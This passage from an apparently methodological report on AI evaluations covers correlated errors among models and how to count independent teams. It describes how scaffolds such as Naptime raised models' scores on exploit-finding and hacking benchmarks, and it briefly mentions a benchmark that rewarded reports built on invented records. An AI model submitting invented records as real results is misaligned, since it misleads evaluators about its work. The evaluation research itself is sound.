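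A scaffold can also do so much of the work that scores barely depend on the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. With this scaffold, the small Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B received identical scores on every repetition of one task, and a script with no AI model scored 96.8 where Claude and Kimi scored 97.5. The scoring was part of the problem because it rewarded well-formed reports even when the records in them were invented, but correcting the scoring alone left all the models tied. When the models also had to make the decisions themselves, eight of them scored between 0 and 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 1. Teams that share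 such a scaffold therefore count as one team for any question about AI models, even if they test different models.

### Different models on agent tasks

On hard benchmarks, agents with different models can look very similar. *ROSTrans* (2026) tested six models on converting robot software to a newer version of its operating framework, with five attempts at each task. The best model solved 16.7 percent of the tasks (18 of 108), and all six together solved 21.3 percent (23 of 108). Of those 23 tasks, 8 were solved by every model and 6 by only one. Depending on how many models solved the remaining nine, the average correlation between models' results is between about 0.68 and 0.82.

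This is far above the figure of just under 0.2 for different models on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, probably because the tasks differ in difficulty. In *ROSTrans*, nobody solved 85 of the 108 tasks, and some types of task were almost never solved, such as those testing the framework's "action" interface, which passed once in 270 attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the models solved nearly every task, and their failures were scattered. Taking several attempts per task also removes some of the noise that lowers a correlation between single runs. Although both values compare teams with different models, using either one for the other benchmark would give a badly wrong estimate.

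### Nine judges and their prompts

The most detailed measurements of shared errors concern AI models used as judges. In Kohli's study, nine judges from seven companies were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. They judged whether, in each of 1,000 pairs of statements, the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

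The effective number of votes barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt (2.17), reversed the order of the three labels (2.15) or made the models' output more random (2.17). It fell to 1.94 when he asked the judges to reason step by step, so the extra reasoning made their errors slightly more alike.

The experiment shows that the models remain similar to one another when the prompt's wording changes. But all nine judges received the same prompt in each condition, so the result doesn't show whether one model behaves differently when two teams word their prompts differently. Different prompts may still make teams more independent.

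*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three quite different prompts to make 21 judges, each of which checked product information against 12,726 product descriptions. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges with the same model and different prompts, and at 0.34 between judges with different models. If the difficulty of the items accounts for all of the 0.34, the correlation from sharing a model, conditional on difficulty, is (0.53 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.29.

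Scarinci and colleagues put the average raw correlation of 0.36 into Kish's formula and get 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges. With the conditional correlation and seven groups of three, the same judges would count as about 13. The effective number is probably between these two, because models from different companies share more than the difficulty of the task. Accuracy, a more practical comparison, averaged 91.8 percent for three judges with different models and one prompt, and 89.9 percent for three judges with one model and different prompts.

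The study could miss some shared errors because the researchers accepted the data generator's label without review whenever most of the judges agreed with it, which happened for 89 percent of the products. If the generator and most judges made the same mistake, it counted as a correct answer. An annotator checked 400 of the accepted labels and found no errors among the 100 on which the judges were unanimous and 12 among the other 300, so the distortion is probably small.

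Different models from the same company are only slightly more alike than models from different companies. In Kohli's panel, same-company pairs correlated at about 0.44 and the rest at 0.39, but there were only two same-company pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93, because the better judges tended to fail on the same items.

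*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same pattern when 15 small models gave rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. On its main sets of questions, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from one model and about 0.6 between different models, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. For the broad question of what AI can do, a shared model therefore seems a much better reason to group two teams than a shared supplier.

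### Does human disagreement measure difficulty?

Kohli grouped items into three bands by how much humans disagreed on them, then shuffled the judges' errors within each band. This cut the average correlation between judges from 0.39 to 0.06, and Kohli concludes that shared difficulty can't explain the original figure. Taken at face value, these figures give a conditional correlation of (0.39 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or about 0.35.

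The conclusion depends on human disagreement being a good measure of which items are hard for AI judges. The bands account for 0.06 of the 0.39, or about 15 percent. If human disagreement had a correlation of only 0.4 with each item's real difficulty for AI judges, it would capture about 16 percent of the variation in that difficulty (0.4 squared). Nine judges with nothing else in common would then produce almost exactly Kohli's result. The control can therefore rule out difficulty as the explanation only if the correlation is considerably higher than 0.4.

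Kohli reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between how much people disagreed about an item and how much the judges did. This is some evidence that the items people find hard are not closely matched to the ones the judges find hard, although disagreement among judges isn't the same as difficulty, since all nine can be wrong together. Difficulty explained 6.8 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy compared with independent judges when items were split into three bands, and still only 13.5 percent with ten bands.

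Kohli also looked at the 179 items on which at least 80 percent of the people agreed. On these, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.30. Ambiguous questions alone therefore probably don't explain why the judges fail together. The shared failures could still come from a habit that the models have in common or from a kind of difficulty that people don't notice.

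The pattern of wrong answers is better evidence that the judges share a habit. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and about half of their errors on those items were calling a pair contradictory when it wasn't, although contradiction was the correct answer for only 16.5 percent of items overall. Difficulty alone would cause errors without pushing all the judges towards one label. The models probably apply a stricter idea of contradiction than most people do. So the conditional correlation is likely above zero, but the data only narrow it to between zero and 0.35.

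### Agreement on wrong answers

On multiple-choice tests, another way to account for question difficulty is to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both fail a question. A hard question makes both models likely to fail, but not necessarily with the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards.

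| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Corrected for chance as in kappa, the models' agreement on wrong answers is about what it would be if one had copied the other's wrong answer in 40 percent of cases on HELM and 34 percent on Hugging Face. These figures are not correlations between columns of a solve table, so they are not valid inputs to Kish's formula.

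Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face, added about 8 points. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised its agreement with others by about 5 points, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate. The more accurate models, which evaluators most want to test, are therefore the most likely to share mistakes.

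The measure can also expose hidden relationships between models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 97 percent for two Llama models, one of which Meta built on the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3. An evaluator who saw such a high figure for two supposedly unrelated entries would have good reason to ask both teams about their base models again.

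Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, though, because many questions have one wrong option that looks much more tempting than the rest, and independent models would often choose it. Models that are guessing may also favour the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that after accounting for overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain letters, but it depended mostly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali also found that a model's errors on different questions were linked when all the questions in a run used the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when the answers were drawn independently. Two teams that use the same prompt and examples may therefore get some of the same errors.

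Later studies found high agreement in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. Forecasts have an extra source of shared error, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran each model five times on hard science questions and counted matching wrong answers across all pairs of runs, so the result depends less on a single lucky or unlucky answer.

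The average correlation between pairs of teams can understate how often every team fails the same task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions and found average error correlations of 0.46 and 0.38. All 15 models failed the same 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other, about 3 percent of each. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer shared failures, even with only one language model per company. The paper calls this comparison overstated, because part of the gap comes from using correlations between right-or-wrong scores where the statistical model requires correlations on an underlying continuous scale. The counts are also small. Evaluators should still count universal failures directly when they can.

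### From judging to solving tasks

Studies of judges and studies of agents both show that models from different companies fail together more often than independent models would, and that two set-ups using the same model resemble each other more than set-ups using different models do. The sizes of the correlations carry over less well from judges to agents.

A judge reads a text and picks from two or three labels in one step. An agent may take a hundred steps, each with some randomness, and a small early difference can make two runs of the same system diverge. Kohli's main experiment used settings that keep a model's answers nearly constant, so its results contain little of this noise. Agents' results can therefore look less alike than judges' results even when the underlying weaknesses are equally similar.

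Agents also fail in ways that judges rarely do. They run out of time, lose track of a long session or stop without an answer. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how accurate they were on questions that all of them answered. A judging study has no scaffold, so it can't detect these failures. Kohli's reworded prompts are also unlike a prompt recipe for agents, which may affect whether the model writes a test, tries again after an error or looks at a file at all.

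A panel of judges usually takes a vote, so shared errors do the most harm when a majority makes them, whereas an elicitation exercise needs only one team to succeed. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, less than the best single model at 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. That last figure may be weak evidence of untapped ability, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would have included a correct answer 98.7 percent of the time. A working program is much harder to produce by luck, so the number of tasks solved by at least one agent is better evidence of ability than the same number for multiple-choice questions.

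### Reference values

The table lists the values that come closest to correlations in a solve table. An asterisk marks a figure calculated here from published totals or shares. A dash means the data don't allow a conditional estimate.

| Systems compared | What they shared | Raw | Conditional | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs of one coding agent | Everything | 0.71–0.82 | up to about 0.4* for an identical system, given the model | Srinivasan and colleagues |
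| SWE-agent and OpenHands | Base model | 0.58* | – | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Three SWE-bench tools on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Base model | 0.56* | – | Totals given in an earlier section |
| Three scaffolds, nearly solved benchmark | Base model | 0.25–0.48* | about 0.25* from the model | Dan and colleagues |
| Three models, same benchmark | Scaffold in a third of pairs | just under 0.2* | – | Dan and colleagues |
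| Leading SWE-bench Verified entries | Partly unknown | 0.71* | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Six models converting robot software | No common model | 0.68–0.82* | – | *ROSTrans* |
| Judges with one model | Base model, not prompt | 0.53 | about 0.29* from the model | Scarinci and colleagues |
| Judges with different models | Prompt in a third of pairs | 0.34 | – | Scarinci and colleagues |
| Nine judges | Prompt | 0.39 | 0 to 0.35* | Kohli |
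| Fifteen leading models answering questions | No single common model | 0.38 and 0.46 | – | *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* |

Suppose ten teams are about to test one named model, six building on the same scaffold and four using their own. The effective number of teams depends on the conditional correlation within the group of six, for which the only published guide is the upper limit of about 0.4. For a plain average of their results on these tasks, the ten teams count as 4.5 independent teams at a correlation of 0.4 and 6.3 at 0.2. An organiser could plan with that range until a solve table is available to replace it.

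## Judging and reporting agreement between teams

When every team fails a task, the task's row in the solve table is all zeros, whether the model can't do the task, every team lacked the right idea, or the task's tests reject correct answers. An effective number of teams can't show which explanation is right, because the conditional correlation used to calculate it comes from tasks on which teams differed.

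Even fully independent teams can all miss the method a task needs. If one competent team in ten would think of it, ten independent teams will all miss it about 35 percent of the time, and three will 73 percent of the time. If nobody in the field has thought of the method yet, adding teams won't help. Evaluators have underestimated models in this way before, and this came to light only when someone tried a new set-up.

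### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) is a set of security tests from Meta. One part gave Meta's and OpenAI's models small programs with a security flaw and asked for an input that would exploit it. The researchers generated most of the programs at random so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. On buffer overflows, where an overlong input overwrites neighbouring data, the top score was 0.05 out of 1. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

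Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, scored 1.00 on the same tests with a system called Naptime. Under the original prompt, the model saw the source code and had to answer without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Naptime let the model reason and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. It also checked answers automatically and allowed up to 20 separate attempts.

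On a second group of tests, with more varied memory errors, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Some of the programs in these tests had an unintended easy solution. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, with that shortcut removed from the second group.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Varied memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
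| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the tools and from letting the model reason at length. On the varied errors, better tools or more attempts alone raised the score only to 0.32, but together they raised it to 0.55. An evaluator who tried each change separately would have seen little reason to continue.

The earlier results did share a method, because one team had tested all the models, from two companies, with the same restrictive format. Their common failure therefore amounted to a single attempt at elicitation. Naptime's prompt also kept an omission from the original, which did not instruct the model to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with that instruction, the score of the smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash on buffer overflows rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

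### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking challenges at high-school level. In the original 2023 evaluation, GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 tasks it considered usable, and the research agent EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues) reported that a Palisade team had solved 81 of 85. The team's techniques were ordinary. The model wrote down its reasoning before each command and made a plan partway through. It had 30 turns instead of 10, five attempts per task, and the software that earlier runs had tried to use.

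These scores come from different models and task lists. Palisade dropped 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. If all of EnIGMA's solves were among the remaining 85 tasks, its success rate on them would have been 85 percent, much closer to Palisade's 95. Palisade's own tests allow a better comparison using a single model, GPT-4o, which solved 43 of the 85 tasks in ten attempts with the old agent design and 79 in five attempts with the new one.

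Some answers may have been in the model's training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those seemed easy to guess. But memorised answers alone can't explain the rise from 43 to 79, because GPT-4o had the same training data under both designs.

In this case, a shared method does not explain the low scores well. The three earlier evaluations used different models, and EnIGMA had its own interactive tools, so the grouping rule would probably have put them in at least two lineage groups. The earlier evaluators may have stopped too soon, since Palisade's score rose steadily over weeks of work. Removing any one improvement from the final agent lowered its score by only two to eight tasks, but the original design lacked most of those improvements. An effective number measures overlap between teams, so readers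 can't use it to tell whether every team did too little work.

### EPAM on SWE-bench

The SWE-bench entries from the software company EPAM look similar, but the evidence is weaker. EPAM's scaffold solved 198 bugs in its first entry, in October 2024, and 314 in its third, with all three entries tagged Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues found five scaffold-model pairs with repeat submissions, and EPAM's score changed by far the most.

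Nobody outside EPAM knows what changed. Martinez and Franch found too little public information to classify the scaffold's design. The model may have changed too, because the tag doesn't distinguish the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from an updated version. Anthropic observed that the updated model corrected itself more often and more readily tried different solutions. Scoring errors probably explain very little, since EPAM's first entry fell only from 39.6 to 39.0 percent when *UTBoost* (2025) rescored the leaderboard.

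All three entries came from one company, so there was no agreement between teams to overturn. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) lists two entries by other teams from October 2024 that had already solved 49 and 53 percent of the bugs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who compared these with the 198 result could see that it was far below what the model could do.

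### Where these benchmarks stand now

These low scores are now out of date. Turtayev and colleagues already considered InterCode-CTF saturated in 2024. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model mostly saturates the benchmarks the company had used to test how well models find and exploit vulnerabilities, so the company has turned to new real-world tasks.

OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks (about 82, or one in six of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI suggested, the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI now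 estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken.

Faulty tests are therefore a serious possible explanation when every team fails. If OpenAI's share applied to the 51 Verified bugs that all top ten entries failed, about 30 would have faulty tests. Liu and colleagues doubt that faulty tests are the main cause, because human annotators had rated those bugs as harder than the ones every entry solved. But fair tests may also be harder to write for difficult bugs, so both findings could be right.

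An evaluator should check the tests first. If they are sound, a very different method is probably a better next step than another similar team. Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared an AI system for finding bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine with a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. In six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer 37, with an overlap of 25 percent. That comparison tends to underestimate overlap, and separate experiments put it at roughly 60 percent, which still leaves many vulnerabilities that only one method would find. If a fuzzer solves a task that every AI team failed, the task is possible, although the model may still be unable to do it.

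### What a report should state

Existing proposals cover part of what a reader needs. Liu and colleagues' five-step audit for solve tables measures how much leaderboard entries overlap and tests whether their scores differ by more than chance. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail with leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. A report on agreement between teams should also include the following.

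| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target question | One named model or AI in general; these tasks or a larger pool |
| Teams and attempts | Number of teams, attempts per task, and set-ups that teams tried and dropped |
| Lineage groups | The rule, the group sizes, the date they became final, and the result under a broader rule |
| Correlations | Within groups and across groups, each with an interval |
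| Effective number for the average | The estimate and its interval |
| Effective number for the best score or the union | The estimate and what it assumes about task difficulty |
| Tasks that no team solved | How many, and what a check of their tests found |
| Unfinished runs | How many, and the results with them counted as failures and left out |

Evaluators can check what teams say about their scaffolds against the traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. Johnson and Helm trained simple classifiers on raw traces and found strong signs of the scaffold and model family, so evaluators can run this check before scoring. Because traces also contain clues about whether a run succeeded, the people who group the teams should see only the classifier's output.

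With invented figures, the summary of such a report could read:

> Twelve teams tried to get the best possible performance from Model X on 120 tasks, with one attempt per task. Before scoring, we sorted the teams into lineage groups of eight, two, one and one. Results correlated at 0.70 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.77) within groups and 0.45 (0.36 to 0.54) across groups, so the conditional correlation is 0.45 (0.35 to 0.55). Teams solved 60 tasks on average. That average is as precise as one from 3.8 independent teams (3.3 to 4.5), and a broader grouping gives almost the same figure. The best team solved 72 tasks, twelve runs of its system together solved 88, and all twelve teams together solved 96. About six independent teams would have solved 96 if the cross-group correlation comes entirely from task difficulty, and about two if all tasks are equally hard. Reviewers found no faults in the 24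 tasks that nobody solved. We don't know whether Model X can't do them or every team lacked the right method. The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of teams.

### Common errors and their direction

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reading the raw correlation as redundancy | Effective number too low |
| Drawing groups after seeing the scores | Effective number too low if the evaluator joins teams that agree, too high if the evaluator separates them |
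| Overlooking a component that every group shares | Effective number too high |
| Keeping only each team's best submission | Average score too high, union too low, effective number probably too low |
| Mistaking many tasks for many teams | Interval too narrow for any claim about other teams |
| Applying one benchmark's correlation to another | Effective number too low if the first benchmark had a wider range of difficulty, too high if it had a narrower one |

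The first error can be large. It would turn the 3.8 in the model paragraph into 1.7.

Grouping teams after seeing their results can create an apparent effect where none exists. An evaluator who picks the most striking of many possible groupings will almost always find that teams agree more within groups than across them.

Keeping only the best submissions distorts several figures. The average no longer describes a typical attempt, and the union of solved tasks leaves out any that only a discarded submission solved. The remaining submissions are probably also more alike than the full set, since strong SWE-bench submissions resemble one another more than weak ones do.

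A large benchmark can make the evidence about teams look stronger than it is. With 5,000 tasks instead of 120, the intervals in the model paragraph would shrink to a few hundredths, but they would still describe the same twelve teams.

Borrowed correlations can be badly wrong. Under Kish's formula, ten teams with different models would count as 3.6 independent teams at the correlation from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro (just under 0.2), but as 1.3 at the correlation from converting robot software (around 0.75). Changing the model is also risky, because a scaffold's strengths with one model may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of Agentless and EPAM's scaffold reversed when the model was GPT-4o instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

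### Whether to report a single number

An effective number may hide too much. The twelve teams above count as 3.8, about six or about two, depending on the question and on an assumption about difficulty. Readers may remember one of these figures and forget what it depends on. Liu and colleagues similarly worry that leaderboard ranks can lead people to act on differences the data don't support, and they would publish broad tiers instead.

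But if a report gives no effective number, readers will probably use the number of teams, which is also a single figure and assumes that the teams shared nothing. For the average score, an effective number of 3.8 with an interval is a much better guide than the count of 12 teams. It also helps an organiser decide whether to pay for another team from the largest group or look for one with a different method. The case for reporting effective numbers therefore seems stronger than the case against, as long as each appears next to the question it was calculated for and none is used alone in a headline.

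Some exercises provide too little data to estimate an effective number of independent teams, either because all the teams belong to one lineage group or because there are too few tasks, as in AI vs. Humans. A report on that contest should omit the effective number, state which agents are known to have used Claude Code, and note that every AI team missed the same challenge.
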